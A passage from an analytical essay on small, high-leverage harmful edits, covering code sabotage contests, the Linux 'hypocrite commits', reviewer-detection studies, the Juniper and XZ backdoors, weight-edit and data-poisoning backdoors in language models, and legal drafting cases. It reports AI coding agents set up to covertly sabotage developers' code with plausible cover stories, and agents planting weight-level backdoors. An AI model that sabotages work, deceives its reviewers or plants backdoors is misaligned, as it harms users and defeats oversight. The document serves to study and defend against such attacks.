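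VeriHarm-Bench comes closest to recording this, because its checks count only damage that is still there at the end. But that damage isn't always permanent, since an owner can restore a deleted file from a backup. The checks can also miss lasting harm. If an agent opens a private file to everyone and later closes it again, they detect nothing, although somebody may have read the file in between. Testers would do better to ask how much harm would remain if someone found and corrected the edit after a day, or after a year.

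Measuring a consequence also requires choosing between expected and worst-case loss. Two of the 19 flaws behind SCONE-bench's $4.6 million accounted for 92 percent of that total. The average is about $240,000 per flaw, but about $22,000 without those two, so neither average describes both a typical flaw and a disastrous one.

Which measure matters depends on whether the edit is accidental or deliberate. Accidental edits fall more or less anywhere, so the expected loss is the right guide to their damage. A person or an AI system that is good at finding high-leverage edits will choose the most damaging one it can find, and an average over random edits would hide that damage. It is therefore natural to compare the consequence of the edit a model chooses with the consequences of random edits of the same size in the same document.

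## Small harmful changes to source code

Programmers were writing harmful code that looks harmless long before AI models could write code. Scott Craver, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Binghamton University, runs the Underhanded C Contest, which has awarded prizes for such code since 2005. Entrants get a simple data-processing task and write short, readable code that appears to do it but also does some specified damage, such as shaving money from transactions. In the contest's *FAQ*, Craver traces the idea to an earlier competition for vote-counting programs that miscounted on election day.

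The 2015 Underhanded C Contest task concerned nuclear disarmament. Two imaginary countries want inspectors to confirm that a warhead is real without seeing its scan, so a program compares the scan with a reference and answers only yes or no. The entrant's version had to answer correctly in general, but accept a fake warhead under unusual conditions that the host country could arrange. Under the rules in the contest's *This Year* (2015), an entry scored more if it was shorter and easier to read, and if the bug could pass for an honest mistake even after someone found it. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without them. The contest received more than 40 entries, according to Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016).

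These rules come close to scoring edit size and detectability, and the task fixes the consequence. But entrants wrote the whole function themselves, so they didn't have to find the right place in somebody else's program. The judges also knew that every entry was malicious, so their verdicts are impressions of how innocent the code looks. Nobody measured how many unsuspecting reviewers it would fool.

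### The "hypocrite commits"

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested unsuspecting Linux kernel developers by sending them small patches under false names. Each patch was supposed to fix a minor problem, but some also introduced a new flaw. Wu and Lu called the flawed patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code) and wrote a paper arguing that they can get through review.

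IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the paper and later investigated it. According to the programme committee's statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), five patches came from two anonymous email addresses. One was unrelated to the study, one was a valid fix that the developers accepted, and three contained flaws. The developers rejected those three for various reasons, not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. The committee concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. With only three flawed patches and varied reasons for rejecting them, the experiments are not much evidence that review works either.

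The ethical objections began in November 2020, when the authors posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. A group of security researchers wrote to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the study appeared to have experimented on open-source developers. The conference then asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which ruled that the study was not research on human subjects. The conference kept the paper, but its committee later said that letting the authors consult the board after the experiment had been a mistake. The committee also found that the authors had given the board too little detail.

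In April 2021, the same research group sent more patches, this time from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, thought they were another experiment. AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* reproduces an email in which he called them "obviously-incorrect". He banned the whole university from contributing. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced that the university had suspended the research the same day it learned of the details. The researchers apologised for not finding a way to ask the developers' permission, and withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

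Kernel developers then reread 435 earlier commits connected with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed another 25. Most of the rest no longer mattered or predated the research group. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) maintains that everything its researchers sent before 9 August 2020 was in good faith. If so, ordinary review had let in at least 64 honest mistakes from this one source and none of the three deliberate flaws.

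The conference committee objected on ethical grounds that the developers had not consented, and that the study risked putting bugs into software many people depend on when a simulated project would have taught at least as much. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader disagreed that the offence was serious, arguing that a bad patch doesn't belong in the same category as an experiment with drugs and that companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference replied that wasted time is also a harm, and that academics need either informed consent or independent oversight. Another commenter pointed out that a senior person approves a company's phishing test.

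That last difference seems the most important. Wu and Lu could perhaps have asked someone in charge of the kernel to approve a test without warning the individual reviewers, but even that would break the project's current rules. The *Researcher Guidelines* in the Linux kernel documentation require every developer involved in an experiment to agree to it explicitly. According to the guidelines, developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions but not intentionally flawed ones.

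### How often reviewers notice a seeded flaw

Asking reviewers for permission can distort the results, because a warned reviewer reads differently. Two online experiments from the University of Zurich avoided this by recruiting people for a code review study without mentioning security, and telling them about the flaws afterwards.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a change of about 140 lines that contained an ordinary bug and a security flaw. The flaw was a failure to check user input, and each reviewer saw one of two versions. For 80 reviewers, the missing check allowed SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which a user's input can change a command to a database. For the other 66, the program accepted a quantity without checking that it was in a sensible range. In the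 first group, 65 percent found the security flaw, but only 21 percent of the second group did, although the remedy is much the same.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without identifying it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the textbook flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unfamiliar one did. Sixty people, 41 percent of the total, never found their flaw. Eight of those with the unfamiliar flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, which suggests that finding one fault can make a reviewer less likely to find another.

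*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how instructions affect what code reviewers find. The researchers put two flaws in a 160-line change and divided 150 participants into four groups. Of the 33 who were simply asked to review the code, one (3 percent) found the first flaw and seven (21 percent) found the second. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46 percent found the first and 61 percent the second. Adding a checklist of security questions made no significant difference, even when the researchers cut it to seven items that all applied to the change.

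According to the paper's summary, the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. For the second flaw, the detection rate roughly tripled, which is still a large effect for one instruction. Several of the uninstructed reviewers said they had been thinking about other things, such as whether the code was readable and well structured. The only uninstructed reviewer to find the first flaw worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about that problem.

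Ordinary review seems to resemble the uninstructed condition. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found through interviews and a survey that most developers do not immediately mention security when asked what they look for. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1 percent of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concern possible security flaws. An edit's detectability can therefore differ several-fold depending on what the reviewer was told, and a tester who reports detectability without the instructions omits one of the most important facts.

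In both experiments, every participant reviewed code that contained a flaw, so the results don't show how often a suspicious reviewer would have rejected good code. The participants were also volunteers reading an unfamiliar program, with no colleague to ask about it. People who know a project well might do better, or they might read a colleague's work less carefully.

### Developers working with a hostile agent

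A developer who works with an AI coding agent is often its only reviewer. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how well developers perform this role. More than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a programming task with an agent that ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent also had a hidden task to sabotage the work, and 94 percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

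In one condition, a safety monitor warned developers about the malicious code. The sabotage succeeded less often in this condition, but 56 percent of the participants still accepted the code.

The researchers attribute the failures to developers reviewing very little of the code, agents giving plausible cover stories, and developers trusting the agents too much. These explanations come from the participants' own feedback, and people may not know why they missed something. It is also unclear how much the failures have to do with AI. In the 2022 experiment, which involved no AI, uninstructed reviewers missed one flaw 97 percent of the time and the other 79 percent. A comparison with human saboteurs would help separate the effect of trust in AI from the ordinary difficulty of noticing what one isn't looking for.

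The experiment set the agents up to commit sabotage, so the 94 percent measures whether people notice it, not how likely agents are to sabotage code on their own. The study had a little over 100 participants across four models, which is too few to rank the models reliably, and the 56 percent comes from only one of its conditions. Participants in a study have less to lose from bad code than employees do, and many companies have a second person review a change before using it. The study also doesn't isolate small edits. Five hours of work with an agent can produce a lot of code, so the developers may have missed the sabotage because there was so much to read.

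The 56 percent is perhaps the more worrying figure, because these developers had a warning in front of them. But whether it is reasonable to ignore a warning depends on the monitor's precision. People who receive many useless warnings, as Google's developers did with the first surviving mutants, may learn to skip them. Developers may take a monitor that raises few false alarms more seriously than one that catches slightly more sabotage.

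### What models recognise and what they write

Models might check the code that developers don't read. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tests a basic part of the skill this requires, using real vulnerabilities from the public CVE database. For each vulnerability, the benchmark shows the model two versions of a function, from before and after the security fix, in random order and asks it to choose one. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the fixed version, so guessing gives about 0.5.

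The researchers ran 14 models on 500 pairs in C and C++ and 500 in Java. When the question didn't mention security, GLM-5 did best on C and C++ with 0.878, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mistral Large 2512 came last with 0.480. Damie and colleagues suggest that a score significantly below 0.5 could indicate malicious behaviour, but 0.480 on 500 pairs is well within the range expected by chance.

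Telling the models to pick the more secure version raised the average score by only 0.021 on C and C++ and by 0.029 on Java. One model, Codestral 2508, scored lower with the instruction on both. Human reviewers gained far more from being told to think about security. The tasks are very different, but the models likely gained less because TOSSS places the two versions side by side, which draws attention to the difference without any instruction. If so, the models' remaining errors come mostly from not understanding what the difference does.

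TOSSS therefore leaves out most of the work of locating a flaw, because a reviewer normally has only one version of a program and doesn't know whether anything in it is wrong. The score may also overstate the models' ability. The fixes are public, so some were probably in the training data. Many fixes also add a check, so a model that merely preferred the version with more checks would beat chance.

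*Broken by Default* (2026) is closer to ordinary review, because the models saw only one version of each program. The researchers collected programs that models had written and that an automatic solver had proved vulnerable, then asked the models to do a security review of 89 of their own programs. The models correctly identified 70, or 79 percent, as vulnerable. All 89 were vulnerable, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. Still, the result suggests that models can often recognise the flaws they write.

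Very small changes in a request can affect whether a model writes code with vulnerabilities. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made random changes to programming requests in five languages. Some changed a single character, some changed three characters in one token, and some replaced a whole token with a similar one. Each request came with two sets of tests, one for whether the resulting code worked and one for whether it was secure. The researchers set the models to give nearly the same output every time for the same request, so that they could attribute differences in the code to the changes in the request.

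Changing a single character in a request sometimes led the model to write vulnerable code instead of secure code. In one example, a typo in the task description led the model to leave out a safety check that it had included before. The code still worked, so a developer who only tried it out would not have noticed the problem. On average, changes near the middle of a request did the most harm. At most of the places where a change could alter the code's security, only a few of the 18 variants tried had that effect, so the place alone wasn't enough to predict the result.

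A one-character change to the request may change many lines of the program, and a reviewer who compares two versions of the program will never see the typing error, because it is in a different document. The researchers chose the changes at random, so the experiment measures the effects of accidental edits. The three main models were all open, and even with the original requests, only 10 to 56 percent of their programs both worked and were secure, depending on the model and language. The researchers saw similar effects in two other open models, but the strongest current models may be less affected.

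Sternfeld and colleagues also tried to predict the flaws before the model wrote any code, by training simple classifiers on its internal state after it had read the request. The classifiers averaged 0.753 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for flaws in which the program fails to check its input, and 0.674 for flaws that come from one bad choice, such as a weak algorithm. The second kind was harder to predict and more closely resembles a high-leverage edit, since the whole flaw may be a single setting.

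### Telling a deliberate flaw from an accident

Since 2024, AI laboratories have also tested whether their models can deliberately plant flaws in code. Outside a test, it would be hard to prove that a model had planted a flaw deliberately, because models make many mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one finding that 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that 12.1 percent of 7,703 AI-written files in public repositories contained at least one detectable weakness.

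Suppose a company has 10,000 such files, 12 percent of which (1,200) contain an accidental flaw, and somebody plants flaws in ten of the others. A perfect reviewer would report 1,210 flawed files, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be sabotaged. Unless the planted flaws look different from the accidental ones, the reviewer can't tell them apart.

Deliberate flaws need not look different from accidental ones. In a comment on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), a kernel developer objected to the idea that a malicious plan leaves recognisable features in a patch, and asked for evidence. In another comment on the article, a reader, PengZheng (2021), answered a similar argument by saying that deliberate flaws could be much harder to find. They can both be right, because an attacker can choose a flaw that reviewers tend to miss but that an honest programmer might have written. The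 contest's extra marks for plausible deniability were meant to reward flaws of this kind.

Honest mistakes can be taken for sabotage too. The patches that led to the ban in April 2021 were poor, but according to the university they were submitted in good faith. On 29 April a maintainer was still describing commits from the university as made in bad faith. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, a message to the kernel mailing list, Machek (2021) noted that there had been no deception that year and asked whether the developers owed the researchers an apology as well.

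Intent hardly matters when deciding whether to accept a patch, because a vulnerability needs fixing whoever put it there. But it does matter when deciding whether to trust the next patch from the same source. Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the code, such as false names, unexplained access or, as with the 2024 backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, a contributor's conduct over a long period. With an AI agent, a single bad line would be very weak evidence of intent, but investigators could also examine the agent's records and run it again on similar tasks to see whether its errors consistently favour somebody.

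### Finding flaws and proving their absence

The obvious defence is to use AI to look for flaws, whatever their origin. A company can instruct an AI reviewer to look for security problems every time, whereas people drift back to thinking about readability. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI reviewers caught between 85 and 91 percent of planted flaws. But an attacker could still get a flaw past a reviewer that misses one in ten, especially by submitting many patches.

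Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing, because a proof covers every input within its stated limits rather than only the inputs that testers thought to try. Somebody first states a property in a precise mathematical language, for example that a program never uses memory outside the space set aside for it. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a separate program checks every step. The proof's author doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a false step fails the check.

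The main obstacle to formal verification has been the amount of expert work it takes. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found bugs and fixed them before it could prove the property.

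One set of proofs covers a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If someone edits the code so that such a crash becomes possible, no valid proof of this property can exist for the new version, and the check will fail. This is true however small or innocent-looking the edit is, and however unusual the trigger, as long as the trigger falls within the limits of the proof.

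The same proof would not stop an edit that uses memory correctly but does the wrong thing. The 2003 Linux edit, for example, changed a value that the kernel was allowed to change, so a proof of memory safety would still have succeeded. The mutation that cancelled a paying customer's membership would have passed too. To rule out such edits, somebody has to write down what the program is supposed to do, such as who may become root and when a membership ends. That takes more work than ruling out crashes, and for much ordinary software nobody has done it.

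A proof also depends on its assumptions. The RISC-V proofs don't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other software built around the library. A proof about source code doesn't protect against faults in the compiler or the chip that runs the program, unless someone has verified those too. It also applies only to the version that was checked, so a project has to run the check again after every edit.

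The specification that states the property then becomes a natural target. If somebody weakens one of its conditions, the checker will still report success, and harmful edits that it used to reject may now pass. This is like changing a definition that fifty other rules rely on. A specification is often shorter than the code it governs and changes less often, so a project could realistically have several people read every change to it and tell them to expect an attack.

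## Backdoors that act only on a trigger

A backdoor does its damage only on an input that testers are unlikely to try, such as the odd combination of options in the 2003 Linux edit.

This makes the consequence hard to measure. Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one of every billion ordinary inputs, and testers try a million inputs. The probability that they ever see the backdoor work is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

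so 999 times out of 1,000 they will conclude that the edit does nothing, as if it were an equivalent mutant. The average harm per ordinary input is close to zero too. But someone who knows the trigger doesn't have to wait for chance, and for that person the edit works on demand.

The consequence of a backdoor depends on who holds the trigger, which nobody can learn by reading the edit. The same code can be harmless because its author has lost the trigger, or an emergency because somebody has published the trigger.

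### Juniper and XZ Utils

Juniper Networks sold firewalls called NetScreen, which many organisations used to encrypt traffic between their offices. In December 2015 its chief information officer disclosed in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015) that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in the firewalls' operating system. One flaw created by the code let an attacker log in as an administrator, and a separate one let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt the traffic. US-CERT's *Juniper Releases Out-of-band Security Advisory for ScreenOS* (2015) urged users to update. The next day, Fortune's *‘Rogue Code’ Found in Juniper Networks Software* (2015) carried a Reuters report that the US government was investigating.

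The decryption flaw came from a very small edit. Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders can't predict, and ScreenOS produced them with a generator called Dual EC, which relies on a fixed constant. Whoever chooses that constant can choose one for which they alone know a secret number that lets them predict the generator's output. Somebody replaced Juniper's constant and a few related values, and changed nothing else in the encryption.

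The altered constant had been in ScreenOS since 2012. A reviewer could have noticed the change, but not that the new constant was bad, because good and bad constants look equally random. Testing would not have helped either, since the firewall still encrypted and decrypted correctly for everyone. An attacker who held the secret could decrypt traffic just by listening to it, without sending the device a trigger. Worrall wrote that Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, but that is weak evidence about the decryption flaw, because eavesdropping leaves nothing to report.

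The administrator flaw shows that an edit's consequences can grow even if the edit itself doesn't change. The flaw depended on a secret password in the code. Within days of the announcement, outside researchers worked out the password by comparing the old software with the repaired version. After that, anyone could use the password on a firewall whose owner had not yet updated it.

The new constant was dangerous only because of earlier and much larger decisions. Cryptographers had publicly warned about Dual EC in 2007, and Juniper adopted it anyway. ScreenOS also had a second generator that should have scrambled the first one's output, but a bug kept it from running. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, conceded "issues" with the second generator but maintained that the repaired software was safe. That software still used Dual EC, with Juniper's own constant, so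 the repair was about as small as the attack. Juniper promised to replace both generators later that year. If the attacker had also needed to add Dual EC and disable the second generator, the same result would have required a far larger edit.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, free compression software that most Linux systems include, was not a small edit by any measure. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending the software's maintainer useful patches. Other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained the backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

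Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He announced the discovery on 29 March, five weeks after the first bad version appeared. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most people run.

The harmful code in XZ Utils was a substantial program in several pieces, which Jia Tan added after more than two years of mostly honest work. The hard part was getting permission to publish releases. A test of high-leverage edits would measure almost nothing that Jia Tan needed, such as patience and a believable manner in emails. It might not measure much that the Juniper attacker needed either. The weakness of Dual EC was public knowledge, so an expert already knew which constant to change. The remaining obstacle was getting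 into Juniper's source code.

The Juniper edit's small size may not be why it lasted longer than the other backdoor. ScreenOS was closed software that few outsiders could inspect, and Freund found the other backdoor because of its effect on speed, not its length. The danger in both cases was that somebody gained secret control over software that many people trusted. "Smallest edit" is a poor description of that danger, though it does describe the method used in one case.

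### Edits to a model's weights

An AI model consists of ordinary code and weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. An attacker can tamper with either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for the code, but explains that a backdoor in the weights is harder to find because the model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Microsoft also found that incomplete or corrupted versions of the trigger that activates a backdoor often work, so someone could set off the backdoor without knowing the exact trigger, and defenders have more chances to find it.

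In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (November 2026) planted a backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter model for command-line work by editing only seven neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, out of more than 12,000 in one layer. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 percent of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions they checked. Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, had come up with the method's central idea in February.

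According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the success rates measure how often the model outputs a harmless test command, not how often a full attack would succeed. On two larger models, the rate ranged from 51 to 99.5 percent, depending on the set-up. One of these models also did slightly worse on a benchmark of ordinary agent tasks, where its pass rate fell from 46.59 to 42.05 percent. A user who had never seen the original score would have no reason to find the lower one suspicious. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

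A single command can start a much larger program, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent's permissions, rather than the size of the edit, limit the harm. The same edit to seven neurons would do much more harm in an agent that holds a company's passwords than in one confined to an isolated machine.

AI agents can also make such edits. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Purdue and Stony Brook universities, had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 put backdoors into models that interpret images. Some of these models screen images for unsafe content, and others read the text in documents. The agents changed the weights directly, without training. Each finished backdoor cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

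The researchers measured each altered model's performance on ordinary images and its attack success rate. The success rate is the share of images that get the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, counting only images that don't get that answer without it. It was 93 to 100 percent for the screening models and 78 to 100 percent for the text readers. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

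The number of altered weights varied far more than the success rate. On a screening model with 4.3 billion weights, one agent changed 632,831 of them and the other changed 13,829, or 0.0003 percent. Both backdoors worked at least 98 percent of the time on every set of test images. The smaller edit took about twice as long to produce and cost three times as much, with no advantage visible in these scores.

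This experiment comes fairly close to testing the whole skill of making a high-leverage edit. The agents chose where to edit and made the edit themselves, and the researchers reported its size, its effect and whether an auditor noticed it. But the researchers fixed the effect in advance, so the agents did not have to work out which change would matter most. The paper's goals also don't include keeping the number of changed weights low. Finally, the results are about model weights, and an agent that edits those well could still be bad at finding the decisive clause in a contract.

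### Noticing an edit that nobody can read

A small edit is no harder for a human reader to spot than a large one, because nobody reads billions of weights. It may even be easier for software to find. Zeng and colleagues point out that legitimate further training changes many weights, whereas a backdoor like theirs changes a few by a lot. They had an AI agent build a detector, which flagged 91.4 percent of the edited models without access to the originals, but also 9.7 percent of the clean ones. If one model in a thousand on a public download site had such a backdoor, fewer than one in a hundred of the models the detector flagged would have one.

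Dabholkar and colleagues got a better result with an auditing agent that flagged every altered model and none of the clean ones. But the study produced only seven altered models, and a detector that misses a third of all backdoors would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time. Neither study is good evidence about how well detection would work against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

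The surest check is to compare the file with a trusted original, which is how the 2003 Linux edit was exposed. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that AI agents can spot suspicious edits, but that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The comparison won't find a backdoor that was already in the original, such as one that came from the training data.

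### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting text there to give a future model an unwanted behaviour is called poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when its prompt contained the trigger, but 100 were not.

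The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, so the 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up roughly 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The backdoor still worked despite this more than twentyfold drop, so how much poison this attack needs is better measured by the number of documents than by their share of the data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is about as mild as such an effect can be, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for more harmful behaviour or for larger models.

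A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs a command the attacker chose. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned, and the backdoor survived when they then turned the models into agents using only clean data. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts for the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9 percent for the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1 percent for the one with 0.6 billion. With the other kind, it succeeded on only 10.5 percent for the largest model. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tests.

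Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. They reason that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is fair for estimating the danger but generous as a score. If every attempt had the same 8 percent chance of working, about 93 percent of prompts would count as successes.

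The poison in this experiment, one-tenth of a percent of the data, also came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. When the researchers used only 2,500 documents, with the less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents should not be taken as enough for every backdoor an attacker might want.

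The two studies also had different results on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues gave all three models the same number of poisoned documents, and the larger ones were much more vulnerable. In the earlier study, size made almost no difference. The later experiment used a harder behaviour and much further training, either of which could explain the gap, and its largest model was still small by current standards. Neither result supports the old hope that large models are safer because their training data dilutes the poison.

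### What "small" refers to

| Study | What the attacker changed | Amount | Share of the whole | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Weights of a finished model | 7 neurons | About 0.001% of weights (estimate) | The command appears in a triggered session |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Weights of a finished model | 13,829 weights | 0.0003% of weights | The trigger changes the answer to the attacker's |
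| Souly and colleagues | Training text | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens, for the largest model | The model produces gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | Training text | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | The command appears in at least one of 32 attempts |

In a model of that size, a neuron typically has about 12,000 weights, so seven neurons have roughly 86,000, about six times as many as the 13,829 in the smallest edit by Dabholkar and colleagues. Which edit looks smaller depends on whether we count neurons or weights, just as the size of a text edit depends on whether we count characters or words.

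No such conversion exists between weights and documents. A document never becomes part of the model, but training on it can shift almost every weight by a tiny amount, so an attack that changes very little of the data may change most of the model. The half-million documents are by far the largest of the four edits by percentage, but the 250 documents might rank close behind them if we counted altered weights instead.

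The percentages also leave out what access each attack requires. To edit weights, an attacker must change the model's file or persuade people to download an altered copy. Poisoning training data may only require publishing text on the web and hoping that a developer collects it. For an outsider, getting half a million documents into a company's training data may well be easier than changing one weight in the company's own copy of the model.

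## Small changes to laws and contracts

A changed line of code takes effect when a computer runs it, but a changed line in a law or contract takes effect through the people who read it. When they disagree, a judge decides what effect the words have. Judges have let a missing punctuation mark change the outcome of a large dispute, and they have also restored an altered text to its original form. So the consequence of a legal edit is often hard to tell from the text alone.

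### A comma, a file number and a retyped release

Maine's overtime law requires extra pay for work beyond 40 hours a week, but exempts people who do certain jobs with food. The list of exempt jobs starts with canning and ends with "packing for shipment or distribution". Oakhurst Dairy's delivery drivers distributed food but didn't pack it. With a comma after "shipment", distribution would clearly have been a separate exempt job, and the dairy would have owed the drivers no overtime. Without the comma, the phrase could also mean only packing, whether for shipment or for distribution.

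In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the dairy's reading seriously. A list normally has "or" before its last item, and this one has no "or" before "packing". Under Maine's drafting manual, legislative drafters should also leave out the final comma in a list. The drivers replied that the name of every undisputed job on the list ends in "-ing", so "shipment" and "distribution" must both be purposes of packing. They added that the same manual calls for care when an item in a list has a modifier.

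The judges concluded that the exemption was ambiguous, even after considering its purpose and history. Maine law requires courts to read unclear wage laws in the way that best protects workers, so the drivers won the appeal. Although the magazine Today's General Counsel called the dispute "The Case Of The $10 Million Comma", the missing comma only made the exemption ambiguous. The rule about unclear wage laws decided who won, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the exemption alone.

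The slip in the General Motors case was a wrong number. In October 2008, the company repaid a financing deal of about $300 million, and its lawyers prepared to cancel the lenders' claims on the property that secured it. American lenders register such claims publicly and cancel them by filing a form that gives the registration number. A paralegal who didn't know the deal searched Delaware's register and found three registered claims. Two belonged to the deal, but the third secured an unrelated loan of about $1.5 billion and covered equipment and fixtures at 42 General Motors sites.

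The lawyers put all three numbers on a checklist and drafted three cancellation forms. They sent copies to General Motors, JPMorgan Chase (the bank that managed both loans for the lenders) and the bank's law firm. According to the Second Circuit's *In Re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), nobody at any of these organisations noticed the mistake. The bank's lawyer praised the documents and asked only for the removal of three surplus words, "for the Investors". Finding the wrong registration number would have required looking it up.

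The mistake was discovered in 2009, after General Motors went bankrupt. If the cancellation was valid, the lenders had lost their priority over the company's ordinary creditors for that property. Ortiz, in *Second Circuit Holds Secured Creditor to Errant Termination Statement Filing*, expected this to affect part, perhaps a very large part, of the $1.5 billion claim. The lenders had made 27 other registrations for the same loan, but this one was by far the most important.

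In 1982, the retailer Dayton-Hudson dismissed one of its lawyers, John Hand, and offered him $38,000 to give up all legal claims against the company. Hand retyped the company's document on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings, paragraphs and punctuation, but added the words "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". The company's representative signed it without noticing the difference. Hand took the money and sued on both grounds the following year. The Sixth Circuit's *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985) quotes a sworn statement in which Hand admitted wanting to "turn the tables" on the company.

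### When a court will correct the text

Courts can rewrite a contract to match what the parties agreed, which lawyers call reformation. The usual ground is mutual mistake, where both parties signed a text that neither intended. Under Michigan law, which governed Hand's case, a mistake by one party is generally not enough, because correcting it would impose a deal the other party never accepted. The exception is when the other party committed fraud or similar misconduct. The party who wants the correction must prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

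Hand objected that people are normally bound by what they sign, whether or not they read it. The court answered that this rule doesn't protect somebody who tricked the other party into not reading. Hand also argued that there was no shared agreement to restore, since he had never meant to give up those two claims. The judges found it enough that he knew what the company thought it was signing. They cited a 1931 Michigan case in which a party to a land sale promised to pay "the 1928 land tax", knowing that the other side took this to cover every tax due.

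The appeals court therefore upheld the lower court's correction, and Hand lost both claims. One of the three judges agreed with the result but doubted that Michigan law allowed a correction. The judge would have been more comfortable cancelling the document, which would have cost Hand the $38,000 but left him free to sue. A correction gives the victim of an edit the original deal, rather than leaving both sides with no deal as a cancellation does.

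The courts, however, held JPMorgan to its mistake with the registration number. Nobody had meant to cancel that claim, and JPMorgan argued that this made the cancellation invalid. The appeals court asked Delaware's Supreme Court what the state's law required. The Delaware court answered that a lender only has to authorise the filing, whether or not it understands what the filing does. It added that lenders would have little reason to check their filings if they could escape the consequences of mistakes. JPMorgan and its lawyers had reviewed and approved the forms, so the cancellation stood.

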